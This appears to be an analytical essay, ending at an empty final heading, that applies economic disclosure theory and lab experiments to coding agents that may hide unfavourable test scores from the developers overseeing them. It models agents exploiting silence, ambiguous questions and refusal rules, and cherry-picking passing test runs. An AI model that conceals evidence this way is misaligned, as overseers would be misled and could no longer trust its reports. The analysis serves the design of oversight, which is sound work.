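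A developer with a long enough record can find out that its belief about q, the chance that an agent is informed, is wrong. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski define disclosure intensity as q(1 − F(t)), the chance that an agent is informed and has a score above the threshold t. Anyone who knows the threshold can calculate q from the observed frequency of disclosure. The developer who believes q is 0.5 expects scores on 29% of hand-offs but receives them on 58%. Dividing that 58% by 58.6%, the share of scores above the threshold, gives the true q of 0.99.

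This method only works if the agent follows the threshold and developers have enough similar hand-offs to count. An agent that sometimes forgets to attach its score would also look ignorant. That does little harm to the developer's estimate of the module if the agent is equally likely to forget good and bad scores, but it would mislead anyone trying to establish what the agent had known.

### Whether the agent knows what the overseer believes

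Besides a correct belief about q, the model assumes that each side knows what the other believes, because Kartik and colleagues make everything common knowledge except the truth and the senders' evidence. This may be roughly right for listed companies. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that each possible q leads to a different share price after a silence, so a manager can look up the "market implied q" from the price. A coding agent usually gets no such figure from the developer.

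Suppose the true q is 0.99 and the developer knows it, but the agent thinks the developer believes it is 0.5. The agent then hides every score below 0.414, expecting the developer to estimate 0.414 when it reports nothing. But the developer expects it to hide only scores below 0.091, and so estimates 0.091. An agent that hides a score of 0.3 therefore gets a lower estimate than if it had reported the score. The developer's estimate is also too low, even though its belief about q is correct, because the modules with no reported score average 0.214.

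Mistakes like this might disappear with experience, since an agent trained on the developer's reactions would learn how the developer estimates its score after silence. But a single model usually serves many developers, and may not be able to tell a suspicious one from a trusting one. Suppose half of them believe that q is 0.5, the other half believe it is 0.99, and all of them understand that the agent treats them alike. The agent compares its score with the average estimate it can expect after silence, so it hides scores below about 0.288. After silence, a developer who believes q is 0.99 estimates the score at 0.156. If the agent could recognise this developer, it would hide only scores below 0.091. Confidence about what the agent knows therefore protects a developer much less when other developers don't share it.

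The overseer's belief can also change partway through. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) adds outside news of doubtful reliability to Dye's model. The news changes both what investors think the company is worth and what they think the manager knows. A public report of a fault in a library could have both effects on a developer overseeing a coding agent. The developer would think less of a module that uses the library, and might also think it more likely that the agent had tested for the fault.

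The agent's own reports can also shift the overseer's confidence. In *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, Einhorn and Ziv (2008) model repeated disclosure and find that a firm that discloses implicitly commits itself to similar disclosures later. If an agent attaches a test score today, the developer has more reason to think that it will run the test tomorrow, and will be more suspicious if no score arrives. Rappoport notes that in several models of this kind, senders prefer early actions that make them look unlikely to obtain evidence later. An agent whose rewards depended on a long series of hand-offs could thus have a reason to withhold even a fairly good score, while an agent rewarded for each hand-off separately would not.

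### Better information with less frequent reports

Better-informed senders can report less often, as Penno (1997) shows in *Information Quality and Voluntary Disclosure*. He uses Dye's model, but links the probability that a manager obtains information to the quality of that information, and studies a broad family of possible relationships between the two. In every case, better information, judged in advance, goes with less frequent disclosure over some range, and in some cases this holds throughout.

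Judging agents by how often they attach a score can favor the one that leaves the developer with less accurate estimates. Consider two agents with different tests. The first agent's test is quick and returns a score on 90% of hand-offs, but half of those scores are random numbers unrelated to the module, and nobody can tell which. The second agent's test is thorough and always right, but it finishes on only 75% of hand-offs. Because the quick test is unreliable, its scores justify estimates only between 0.25, for a score of 0, and 0.75, for a score of 1. This narrower range does not affect how often agents disclose, which in the uniform case depends only on q, the share of hand-offs on which the test returns a score. The agent with the quick test therefore reports on 68% of hand-offs, and the agent with the thorough test on 50%. Yet the developer's average squared error is 0.067 with the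 quick test and 0.037 with the thorough one.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski think Penno was too pessimistic about inferring anything from disclosure frequency, and they attribute his mixed results to a restrictive choice of functions. In their own model managers choose q, and under certain conditions the relationship runs in only one direction, with managers whose forecasts are less precise disclosing more often, as Penno also found. In the simplest version, a manager with no news profits by buying the company's shares after silence has lowered their price, and chooses q with that profit in mind. This mechanism doesn't carry over well to coding agents, because a coding agent gains nothing when a developer underrates its work.

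Poor reading can also make disclosure more frequent. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) study a firm whose report is accurate but whose investors read it with random error. The investors know that firms report only values above a threshold. When they are unsure exactly what a report said, they take this into account, and on average they overestimate the value of a firm just above the threshold. This makes disclosure more attractive to firms near the threshold, so the threshold falls and more firms disclose.

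Noisy reading also breaks the rule that the spread of scores has no effect on how often senders disclose. Bertomeu and colleagues find that a wider spread then makes disclosure less frequent, because reading errors blur the differences between firms less. If a developer starts to receive scores on more hand-offs, the agents may be running the test more often, or they may have learned how carelessly people read their reports.

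## What checks, penalties and direct questions do to the threshold

A developer who receives no score can look for traces of a test, penalise agents that hide results, or ask the agent directly. All of these change what an agent gains by staying silent, and some lead agents to hide more scores.

In the uniform example with q = 0.9, agents hide scores below 0.240. Suppose the developer runs a check after every silence, and the check succeeds half the time. The agent knows these odds but has to choose its report before the check runs. The effect depends on what the developer learns from a successful check. All figures are original calculations from the uniform model.

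| What a successful check establishes | Threshold | Scores the developer never sees, per 100 hand-offs | Credit lost by an ignorant agent | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.240 | 21.6 | 0.260 | 0.0192 |
| That an informed agent had a score | 0.206 | 18.5 | 0.191 | 0.0166 |
| That an ignorant agent had none | 0.187 | 16.8 | 0.157 | 0.0152 |
| The hidden score itself | 0.299 | 13.5 | 0.201 | 0.0164 |

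### Proof that a score exists

If the developer finds a charge for computing time that only the test could have caused, it knows that the agent had a score but not what the score was. It then estimates the score to be the average of all withheld scores, 0.103. If the check finds nothing, the developer estimates 0.309. An agent that stays silent expects the average of these two estimates, 0.206, so it discloses any higher score.

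The estimate of 0.309 is well above the 0.240 for silence without a check, because an agent is more likely to be ignorant when a check could have exposed withholding and didn't. Ebert and Schneider (2017), in *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?*, separate two effects of a better check. It discourages silence by exposing more withholding agents, but it also makes silence more valuable for those it misses. They prove that the first effect is stronger for a large set of distributions. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, had also found that the threshold falls as investors become more likely to learn whether a firm has information.

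False alarms weaken the check. If it also flags 10% of ignorant agents, the threshold is 0.221 instead of 0.206. (How accurate real checks are is an empirical matter.)

The threshold also depends on whether the agent gets a second chance to disclose. Suppose the developer says that it knows about the test and asks for the score. The agent can no longer pass off silence as ignorance, so it shows the score. But an agent that cares only about the final estimate then risks nothing by staying silent at first, so the initial threshold rises to 0.299, the same as when the check recovers the score. *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure* (Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about managers. Leaks that show only that a manager knows something put the most pressure on managers who care about short-term prices, because the others can wait and respond if a leak occurs.

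### Proof that no score exists

A check might prove that the test could not have run, for example by finding a record of a missing dependency. If the check succeeds for half of all ignorant agents, those agents get the fair estimate of 0.5. The remaining silent agents are then more likely to be hiding something. Among agents without proof of ignorance, there are now eighteen informed agents for every ignorant one, up from nine before the check. This has the same effect on the threshold as raising q from 0.9 to about 0.947.

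This check also reduces the developer's error the most, even though it never uncovers a score. Without any check, about 78% of the squared error comes from modules that no one tested, because the developer values them at 0.240, although they average 0.5. Confirming that half of these modules were untested removes much of that error. When q is high, an overseer may therefore gain more from letting honest agents prove their ignorance than from catching those that conceal scores.

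### Recovering the score itself

If the check recovers the hidden score, withholding carries no extra risk. An agent with a score of 0.27 gets 0.27 whether it discloses or stays silent and the check succeeds, so its choice matters only when the check fails. The developer then thinks the agent is more likely to be ignorant, because the check would have uncovered half of the withheld scores. This makes silence worth 0.299, which is more than the 0.27 from disclosing, so the agent stays silent.

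Agents now withhold about 27 scores per 100 hand-offs instead of 22, but the developer recovers half of them, so the number that stay hidden falls to 13.5. The newly silent agents do little harm because their scores, between 0.240 and 0.299, are close to the developer's estimate of 0.299.

Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, prove both points in a more general model, where a financial analyst may discover and publish what a manager knows. An analyst who mostly finds things managers already know makes them disclose less, and one who mostly finds things they don't know makes them disclose more. Either way, the public ends up better informed. The effect on the threshold depends on the chance that the analyst finds nothing when the manager is ignorant, divided by the chance that the analyst finds nothing when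 the manager is informed. A ratio above 1 raises the threshold. In the coding example, the ratio is 2 when the check recovers hidden scores. The same formula gives one half for a check that clears ignorant agents.

If a developer writes an equivalent test and runs it on a random half of the silent modules, the ratio is exactly 1. The threshold stays at 0.240, because leaving a module out of a random sample gives no information about the agent. The average squared error halves to 0.0096, which is lower than with any check in the table, though running the test may take more resources than searching for traces of a test.

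Real checks will often find the score in some cases and only signs of a test in others. Suppose that 80% of successful checks recover the score and 20% prove only that it exists. As the success rate rises from zero to 50%, the threshold rises from 0.240 to 0.272. It then falls to 0.229 at a success rate of 90% and 0.046 at 99%. Ebert and colleagues find this pattern in general, with more frequent leaks reducing disclosure while leaks are rare and increasing it once they are common enough. An overseer that improves a weak check could therefore see agents report less at first.

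Outside reports that may be false create a different problem. Suppose a monitoring model reads the agent's session and reports the score, but sometimes makes the number up. It reports 0.6, and the agent has attached nothing. The developer expects an agent with a score of 0.6 to show it, so the developer concludes that the report is false. If false reports are more common when there was no test, the developer also concludes that the agent is probably ignorant, and raises its estimate. An agent whose score is just above the threshold can exploit this by staying silent so that a correct report looks false.

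*Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) shows that no single threshold can be an equilibrium with these outside reports. Senders hide very bad evidence, show very good evidence, and randomise in between. This middle range starts above the threshold that would apply without the reports, so senders disclose less. The developer still gets some information from the reports, but the paper's analysis does not establish whether the developer is better informed overall.

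### Making silence costly

An overseer can also penalise withholding. Kartik and colleagues use the term "concealment cost" for anything that makes an informed party worse off for staying silent, such as a fine, a loss of reputation or a dislike of hiding things. They give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims.

Suppose withholding costs the agent 0.05, in the same units as the developer's estimate. The agent now discloses any score above the value of silence minus 0.05, so the equilibrium condition becomes

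t = V(t) − 0.05

With q = 0.9, the threshold is 0.194, compared with 0.240 when there is no penalty for withholding. The threshold falls by nearly the full amount of the penalty. The value of silence rises slightly, to 0.244, because fewer agents withhold, even though those who still do have worse scores.

The threshold falls more slowly as the penalty grows. A penalty of 0.1 lowers it to 0.154, and a penalty of 0.25 lowers it to 0.070. Full disclosure requires a penalty of 0.5, which equals the average score, because an agent with a score of zero would gain that much by staying silent if every other agent disclosed. This holds for any q below 1.

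A penalty that depends on suspicion cannot bring about full disclosure. Frenkel and colleagues add a reputational penalty for managers who are silent when an analyst publishes. The penalty grows with investors' belief that the manager was hiding something. Managers then disclose more, but never everything, because if they all disclosed everything, investors would have no reason to suspect anyone and the penalty would disappear.

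The developer can impose a fixed penalty for withholding without detecting it. In the equations of Kartik and colleagues, a concealment cost is equivalent to a bonus for disclosure, so giving an agent 0.05 for every score it attaches, good or bad, would also lower the threshold to 0.194. Ignorant agents cannot collect the bonus, which seems unfair to them, but this does not change what any informed agent does.

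### Adding a second source

When there is a concealment cost, a second sender with independent evidence makes the first one disclose more, though it makes no difference when messages are costless. The developer's own test on a random half of silent modules acts as a second source. It reveals the true score half the time, so an agent that stays silent gets the value of silence only in the other half. This halves the gain from withholding but leaves the concealment cost at 0.05. The effect is the same as doubling the cost, so the threshold falls from 0.194 to 0.154.

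Kartik and colleagues prove this for senders whose reports are informative but not conclusive. A sender at the threshold knows that silence makes the receiver too optimistic, and expects another sender's report to correct some of that optimism on average, which makes silence less attractive. As each sender discloses more, the others have more reason to disclose too. The result still holds when the senders report one after the other, so a coding agent would disclose more if a second agent were due to review its work. It also holds when the receiver does not know whether a given sender wants the estimate to be high or low.

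If attaching a score instead lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, adding a second source makes the agent disclose less, raising the threshold from 0.294 to 0.354. Overseers who want to use several agents therefore have a reason to reduce this loss first.

### Damages for hidden evidence

Penalties can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who must pay damages if someone later discovers that the seller hid an estimate of an asset's value. Sellers disclose less often when the damages increase or discovery becomes more likely.

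The damages in this model are a multiple of the buyer's overpayment, which is the price after silence minus the price the buyer would have paid after disclosure. The undecided sellers are those whose estimates are almost as high as the price after silence. They overcharge by very little, so they would owe almost nothing. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, an earlier version, shows that if the chance of discovery times the multiple is below 1, the seller can ignore the damages when choosing whether to disclose, and still gains by withholding whenever silence brings a higher price.

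Buyers expect to receive damages if it turns out that the seller hid something, so they pay more than they otherwise would for an asset whose seller has disclosed nothing. The higher price then tempts more sellers to stay silent.

In the coding example, suppose the developer discovers half of all withheld scores and the agent's vendor refunds the whole overpayment. The threshold is 0.299, the same as for a check that recovers the score half the time, because in both cases half of the agents that withhold end up with what their score was worth. If the vendor instead paid an equal fine to a regulator, the developer would expect no compensation and the threshold would stay at 0.240. A fixed cost of 0.05 lowers it to 0.194. The form of a penalty and who receives it can therefore matter more than its size.

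Once the expected damages exceed the overpayment, the seller no longer profits from hiding bad news. Smaller damages can still do some good. Dye finds that when the seller can invest in the asset before selling it, higher damages lead to more investment. A vendor facing such damages might produce better modules and report fewer bad results about them.

### Asking the agent directly

The developer could also ask, "Do you have a score from this test?" So far, "truthful-only" has meant that a sender cannot misstate its evidence, which leaves open whether it can misstate what it knows.

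Suppose truthfulness covers both. An ignorant agent answers "no" and gets an estimate of 0.5. An informed agent cannot say "no", so if an agent says anything else, or nothing, the developer knows it has a score. Silence then unravels for any value of q, just as it does when q is 1. The developer's average squared error falls to 0.0083, all of it from modules that had no test.

Suppose the agent must be truthful about any evidence it reports, but not about whether it has any. An agent with a score of 0.1 cannot claim 0.6, but it can say that it ran no test. An overseer who asks whether it ran one then learns no more from "no" than from silence, so the threshold stays at 0.240.

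Truthfulness limited to checkable statements is easier to justify, because when an agent says "I ran no test", the developer has no test to rerun to check the claim. An overseer that relies on the answer needs either a record of the session or some reason to think that the agent is also honest in statements nobody can check.

If half of all agents are honest about what they know, this helps less than one might hope, because the other half can hide more behind "no", just as they could behind silence. They hide scores below 0.299. The developer never sees 13.5 scores per 100 hand-offs, the same as with a check that recovers half of the hidden scores.

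An honest agent may also overlook a score somewhere in a long session and sincerely but wrongly answer "no". If agents overlook good and bad scores equally often, "no" is still worth 0.5, and agents that notice their scores still disclose them. The developer does not learn the overlooked scores, although nobody has lied or chosen to withhold anything.

Mistakes by ignorant agents weaken the inference more. An agent that cannot rule out having a score cannot truthfully say "no", and if it says "I'm not sure", agents with bad scores can pass as ignorant by declining to answer. When only half of the ignorant agents can answer "no", the threshold is 0.187, the same as with the check that clears half of them. When 90% can, it is still 0.095. How well asking directly works therefore depends heavily on agents' self-knowledge, including whether they know when they have nothing to report.

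Refusals are harmless in this game as long as only agents with something to hide have a reason to refuse. AI systems may refuse for other reasons, such as a rule against discussing internal tools. Suppose such a rule makes agents refuse on a random 10% of hand-offs, regardless of whether they have a score or what it is. Agents that are free to answer can then refuse too, and the developer can't distinguish them from agents bound by the rule. They hide scores below 0.249, so the developer is no better off than if it had never asked. Being able to see when the rule applied would help the developer, because any other refusal would again suggest a low score.

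The word "relevant" creates a similar loophole. If the developer asks for relevant evidence, an agent with a score of 0.1 may decide that the test was too unreliable to count and say "no" without stating anything clearly false. If half of informed agents can interpret the question this way, those agents answer "no" when their score is below 0.299. A question such as "Did any test in this session return a score?" leaves less room for interpretation.

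A narrow question works only if the overseer knows what to ask about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) studies a monopolist whose customers do not all know that a product might have a certain harmful effect. The larger the share of unaware customers, the less likely the firm is to disclose the effect, because disclosure would also alert customers who suspected nothing. Like those unaware customers, a developer who has never heard of a fault in a library cannot ask about it specifically and does not take silence about it as a bad sign. A broad question covers more, but it leaves the agent to judge what belongs in the answer.

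### Choosing not to know

So far, whether the agent has a score has depended on chance. If the agent instead chooses whether to run the test, strict disclosure rules can leave the developer with less information.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) and Shavell (1994) both examine testing and disclosure together. Kartik and colleagues describe both as studies of mandatory disclosure, which amounts to an infinite concealment cost. In the coding example, suppose every agent can run the test, running it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, and the developer cannot see whether the agent ran it.

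If agents are free to withhold, they all run the test. An untested module gets only the value of silence, but an agent that has a score can disclose it whenever it is higher than that value. Whatever the developer believes about q, this option is worth at least 0.125 to the agent, which is more than the test costs. Since every agent runs the test, q is 1, and every agent discloses.

Suppose a rule forces agents to disclose any score they have, and the developer can enforce it perfectly. The developer then knows that a silent agent has no score, and that agent gets 0.5. An agent that runs the test also gets 0.5 on average, but loses 0.05 by running it, so no agent runs the test and the developer learns nothing about any module. The result is the same if agents always answer truthfully when asked whether they have a score.

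Weaker measures reduce the incentive to test without removing it. In the earlier example, where 10% of agents cannot run the test and the rest do, running it raises an agent's expected estimate by 0.289 if there is no check. This gain falls to 0.223 with the check that recovers scores, to 0.212 with the check that proves a score exists, and to 0.174 with the check that clears ignorant agents. In each case, the gain equals the credit that an ignorant agent loses, divided by q. Suspicion of silent agents is unfair to those that could not run the test, but it also gives the others a reason to run it.

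Dahm, González and Porteiro find the same trade-off in a model where an agency spends resources on detecting withheld information and fines the firms that withheld it. Stricter enforcement makes firms report less selectively but also search for less information, so the right amount of monitoring has to balance the two effects.

Deadlines can have a similar effect. In Lee and Marinovic (2023), *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency*, a manager can pay to learn about the firm sooner. The longer the manager stays silent, the more investors suspect bad news and the lower the share price falls, until it is worth paying for information in the hope of finding good news to disclose. If the manager must reveal everything on a fixed date, he stops searching shortly before that date, because good news would bring little extra benefit by then. A coding agent that faced a full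 audit at the end of each week might likewise stop running optional tests a day or so before the audit.

Rewarding disclosure avoids part of this problem. A bonus of 0.05 for attaching a score and a penalty of 0.05 for withholding one both give a threshold of 0.194. But the penalty reduces the gain from running the test from 0.289 to 0.275, because an agent without a score can't be penalized. The bonus raises the gain to 0.325, though the overseer must make sure that agents can't collect it with worthless tests.

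Agents that choose their own tests may have a lot of freedom to withhold results. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), a sender privately designs tests, runs as many as circumstances allow and shows a receiver only the results it likes. The receiver does not know how many tests the sender could run. The sender can do as well as if it had publicly committed to the best possible test and to reporting the result, provided that it can always run at least one test and that some response by the receiver would be bad enough for the sender.

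One of their examples can be adapted to the coding agent. Half of all modules are sound. The developer gains 1 from shipping a sound module and loses 3 from shipping a faulty one, so it ships a module only if it is at least 75% sure that the module is sound. The agent wants every module shipped. It designs a test that sound modules always pass and faulty ones pass 20% of the time, and repeats it on fresh inputs. After each run there is a 50% chance that the agent cannot run the test again. If the module passes any run, the agent shows the developer one passing result and nothing else.

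A faulty module gets at least one pass a third of the time. The developer accounts for this, so a reported pass makes it exactly 75% sure that the module works. It therefore ships two thirds of all modules, a quarter of them faulty, and on average gains nothing over shipping none. This happens even though the agent has shown real evidence at every hand-off and the developer has interpreted all of it correctly.

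## How people and companies behave when silence is ambiguous

The developer in that example draws the right conclusion whenever the agent leaves something out. Economists have tested whether people do this in lab experiments, by giving one student, the sender, a number that others cannot see and paying the others to estimate it or act on it. The experiments also show whether senders hide as much as the model predicts, and whether they hide less when they are more likely to be informed.

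### Senders who may know nothing

King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, tested Dye's model with a seller and several buyers. The seller's asset was worth between 15 and 85, in steps of 10, with every value equally likely. The seller knew the value with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.7, and buyers knew this probability. For these values, the model has informed sellers hiding at most the lowest value when q is 1, the lowest two when q is 0.9 and the lowest three when q is 0.7. (This prediction is an original calculation, as are the other worked figures below.)

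According to the account in Ueeda (2001), *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?*, sellers hid a wider range of values as q fell, but their behavior did not match the exact predictions. When q was 1, sellers stayed silent in 8 of 34 cases. The seller would have had the lowest value, and so lost nothing by silence, in only about four of those 34 cases.

In *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition*, Ackert, Church and Sankar (1998) studied disclosure between competitors. Two producers had the same cost per unit, which was 2, 4 or 6. One of them, the manager, learned the cost with probability q, which the researchers varied, and could reveal it to the other. Each producer earned more when the other produced less, so managers wanted their competitors to think that costs were high and had reason to hide a cost of 2. In the model, managers hide only that cost when q is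 0.7 or 0.9, and reveal every cost when q is 1.

| q | Managers who revealed a cost of 2 | A cost of 4 | A cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16% | 60% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 28% | 35% | 53% |

Managers revealed more when q was 0.9 than when it was 0.7, which is consistent with a higher q lowering the threshold. But they revealed least when q was 1, where the model predicts full disclosure. Ackert and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Only eight managers made the choices in each row, so a few unusual people could have had a large effect. Disclosure was also lowest at q = 1 in a second experiment, where the manager bore the cost, but the differences there were not statistically significant.

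*Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists* (Jansen and Pollak, 2014) reports a larger experiment in which both firms could hold evidence. In it, 210 students played firms that might learn whether demand was high or low. Firms that compete by choosing how much to produce should hide high demand, to discourage the other firm from producing more. Firms that compete on price should hide low demand, so that the other firm does not cut its price. The table covers versions in which high and low demand were equally likely. In all of them, the model predicts that firms always reveal welcome evidence and never reveal unwelcome evidence.

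| Firms choose | Firm's q | Other firm's q | Welcome evidence revealed | Unwelcome evidence revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.9 | 0 | 97.8% | 46.4% |
| Output | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85.5% | 56.1% |
| Output | 0.3 | 0.9 | 87.7% | 56.5% |
| Output | 0.9 | 0.3 | 87.9% | 34.4% |
| Price | 0.9 | 0 | 94.7% | 38.9% |
| Price | 0.9 | 0.9 | 84.5% | 41.9% |

Students were selective in the right direction every time, but they revealed far more unwelcome evidence than the model predicts. Against an opponent with a q of 0.9, they revealed unwelcome evidence about equally often whether their own q was 0.3 or 0.9. That agrees with the model, but it is a weak test because, with only two equally likely levels of demand, the model predicts the same choice at both values of their own q.

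In another version, q should have mattered. Low demand had a 90% probability, and one firm had a q of 0.3 while the other had 0.9. In theory, the less informed firm should now reveal high demand and hide low demand. Its opponent probably knows the demand already, so disclosing high demand mainly shows the opponent that this firm knows it too and will produce a lot. Students in this position did the opposite, revealing low demand 93.5% of the time and high demand 36.6%. They seem to have considered what their opponent would learn about the market but overlooked that disclosure would also show they were informed.

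At the end of the experiment, Jansen and Pollak asked the students for a complete plan before anyone knew the demand. In the output versions where the model predicts hiding high demand, 42 of 90 students chose to hide it and 39 chose to reveal everything. Jansen and Pollak suggest that some people dislike silence because they see it as a kind of lie. Rappoport's result about honest senders implies that a large group who reveal everything makes silence look more innocent, which makes it easier for everyone else to hide information.

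The students playing the firm that never learned demand responded to silence rather well. In the first version in the table, they produced about 85 units when the opponent revealed low demand, 109 when it revealed high demand and 105 when it revealed nothing. Given how often opponents hid high demand, the chance of high demand after silence was about 83%, which implies an output of about 104 or 105. A firm that assumed a silent opponent did not know demand would have produced about 97. The price version with the same values of q gives an equally close match. The comparison is rough, because a firm's best output also depends on what it expects its opponent to produce, but it gives no sign that the students trusted silence too much.

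### Receivers who trust silence too much

In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), receivers knew that the sender had the information. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and either reported it truthfully or sent a blank message. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more from high guesses and receivers from accurate ones. The instructions made clear that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report. Since the sender always knew the number, receivers should guess 1 after a blank message, and senders should report every number from 2 up.

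The 324 participants played 45 rounds each, with a new partner nearly every time. Some kept one role throughout, and others switched roles at random. One group saw the secret number and their own earnings after every round, and the rest got no feedback.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
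| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high after silence. That made it profitable to hide a 2, and senders understood this. When senders in fixed roles were asked afterwards what receivers had guessed after silence, they said 2.27 on average, which was almost exactly right. Receivers were less accurate about senders. They thought senders had reported a 2 about 27% of the time, when the true rate was over 40%, so they overestimated how often a silent sender had a 2.

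People who had played the sender and hidden low numbers themselves still guessed too high when someone else was silent. When Jin and colleagues raised the monetary stakes tenfold for one last decision, senders came closer to their best choice, but receivers improved very little.

Feedback after every round helped. Over the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average after silence, and the true average was 1.46. Receivers in fixed roles without feedback were still guessing 2.18 when the true average was 1.59. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed many participants how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, which is enough to work out the right guess, but guesses after silence did not fall.

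### Doubt and credulity

A sender can benefit from silence because the receiver reasonably suspects ignorance, or because the receiver fails to suspect concealment. Both can lead the receiver to make the same guess. If senders had no number 28% of the time, a perfectly rational receiver would guess 2.24 after silence, and informed senders would hide every 1 and 2. Jin and colleagues observed the same guess in fixed roles without feedback, even though every sender had a number.

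Rational doubt and credulity can be told apart by comparing receivers' guesses with the numbers senders withheld. Rational receivers are right on average, so if their doubt were rational, the withheld numbers would have averaged 2.24, as the guesses did. In the experiment they averaged 1.73. Concealers gain at the expense of honestly ignorant senders when doubt is rational, and at the expense of receivers when receivers are credulous and every sender is informed.

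Credulity also changes what an overseer can achieve by becoming surer that an agent is informed. Without feedback, the average guess was about 40% of the way from the true average of the unreported numbers to 3, the average of all numbers. Suppose developers in the coding example make the same proportional error, and agents know it.

| q | Threshold with correct inference | Threshold with credulous developers | True average of silent modules, credulous developers |
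|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.402 | 0.336 |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.352 | 0.254 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.296 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.143 |

The effect of developers' credulity is small when q is low and becomes large as q rises. Even when credulous developers know for certain that every agent ran the test, agents can hide the worst 29% of scores. Better evidence about what agents know is then of limited use unless developers also learn to infer bad scores from silence.

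The 40% is an average over very different people. Jin and colleagues estimated that most receivers either allowed almost fully for concealment or ignored it almost entirely. As when developers disagree about q, an agent that cannot tell these people apart would hide more from the careful ones than it would if it could identify them.

Some groups of receivers are wary of silence. Ueeda ran auctions in which three buyers bid for an item after its seller revealed or hid its value. In the versions that banned lying, the winning bid after silence was on average below the item's true value, so buyers were if anything too suspicious. Ueeda also describes an experiment by Chow and colleagues (1996) in which sellers stayed silent 41.7% of the time even though disclosure was free, partly because some buyers kept bidding high.

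Feedback probably explains some of this variation. The firms in Jansen and Pollak's experiment saw the outputs and the price after each of 50 rounds, so they could work out what demand had been. But that experiment also differed in its payoffs and participants, who were mostly business and economics students, so we can't tell from the comparison whether feedback was the cause.

### Competing sellers and visible gaps

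Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that competing sellers disclosed more, but that buyers became more naive, which cancelled the benefit. Just reading that a market was competitive made buyers somewhat less sceptical, apparently because they felt safer.

A partial report might also make people more suspicious, since it puts a missing result next to one the sender chose to show. Farina and Leccese (2025) tested this in *Hiding a Flaw?* by giving senders either one secret number from 1 to 5 or two independent ones. A sender with two could reveal both, one or neither. In theory, a sender who reveals only one of the two must be hiding a 1.

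With two numbers, senders revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% when they had only one. Overall disclosure rose from 57.2% to 65%. Yet receivers were no more sceptical. In both versions they guessed close to 3 for a hidden number, almost as if silence meant nothing. Farina and Leccese also asked people about their beliefs, which explain the difference. Senders with two numbers wrongly expected receivers to become more suspicious of a hidden number. The extra disclosure therefore depended on this mistake, and senders might well have gone back to hiding low numbers if they had seen the receivers' guesses.

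### Estimating q from company records

Some companies know what they are hiding. A film studio has seen its own film, so q is 1 when it refuses to show the film to critics before release. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), cited by Jin and colleagues, found that studios do this with their weaker films and that audiences do not fully infer that a withheld film is weak. Farina and Leccese cite signs of learning outside the laboratory, from a study of streetcar companies in the 1890s by Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020), in which disclosure increased with learning.

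A missing earnings forecast is harder to interpret, because the manager may not have known anything. Farina and Leccese cite Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020) as showing that managers strategically withhold information from investors. Nobody can observe this directly, but a company's actual earnings come out later whether or not its manager forecast them, and researchers can use Dye's model to infer withholding from those earnings.

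Suppose a researcher has records of 1,200 company quarters. Earnings were above a level t in 800 of them, and managers had issued forecasts in 600 of those 800 but in none of the 400 quarters with earnings below t. In the model, only ignorant managers stay silent about good news, so the probability q that a manager is informed is 600/800, or 0.75. If managers are equally likely to be informed in bad quarters, they knew the bad news and withheld it in 300 of those 400 quarters, which is half of the 600 quarters without a forecast.

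The estimate of q comes entirely from good quarters, and the records don't show whether it also holds in bad ones. If trouble at a company tends to disrupt internal reporting, managers might be informed in only half of the bad quarters. They would then have withheld 200 forecasts instead of 300, and the researcher would see the same data.

The method also counts every silence about good news as ignorance, but a manager may keep good news quiet to avoid attracting competitors. If that explained 80 of the 200 silent good quarters, q would be 0.85. Managers would then have withheld bad news in 340 quarters instead of 300, and 420 of the 600 silences would be withholding.

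Real managers do not follow a clean threshold either. Ackert and colleagues describe early studies in which only companies with good news issued forecasts, and later ones in which forecasts were unbiased on average, which suggests that companies disclosed bad news too. Having to allow for managers who reveal everything or who fear lawsuits makes it harder to estimate how many silent managers were hiding something.

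A researcher could instead use the q that the share price implies. This works only if investors draw the right conclusion on average. If they are credulous, the researcher will mistake their credulity for managers' ignorance.

The data from Jin and colleagues show how large these errors can be. Every sender in their experiment had a number, so the true q was 1. In fixed roles without feedback, senders reported 91% of their 3s, 4s and 5s, so estimating q from the silences about good news gives 0.91. Working backwards from receivers' average guess of 2.24 gives 0.72, an error three times as large. Both estimates wrongly imply that some senders had no number.

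### What carries over to people who oversee AI systems

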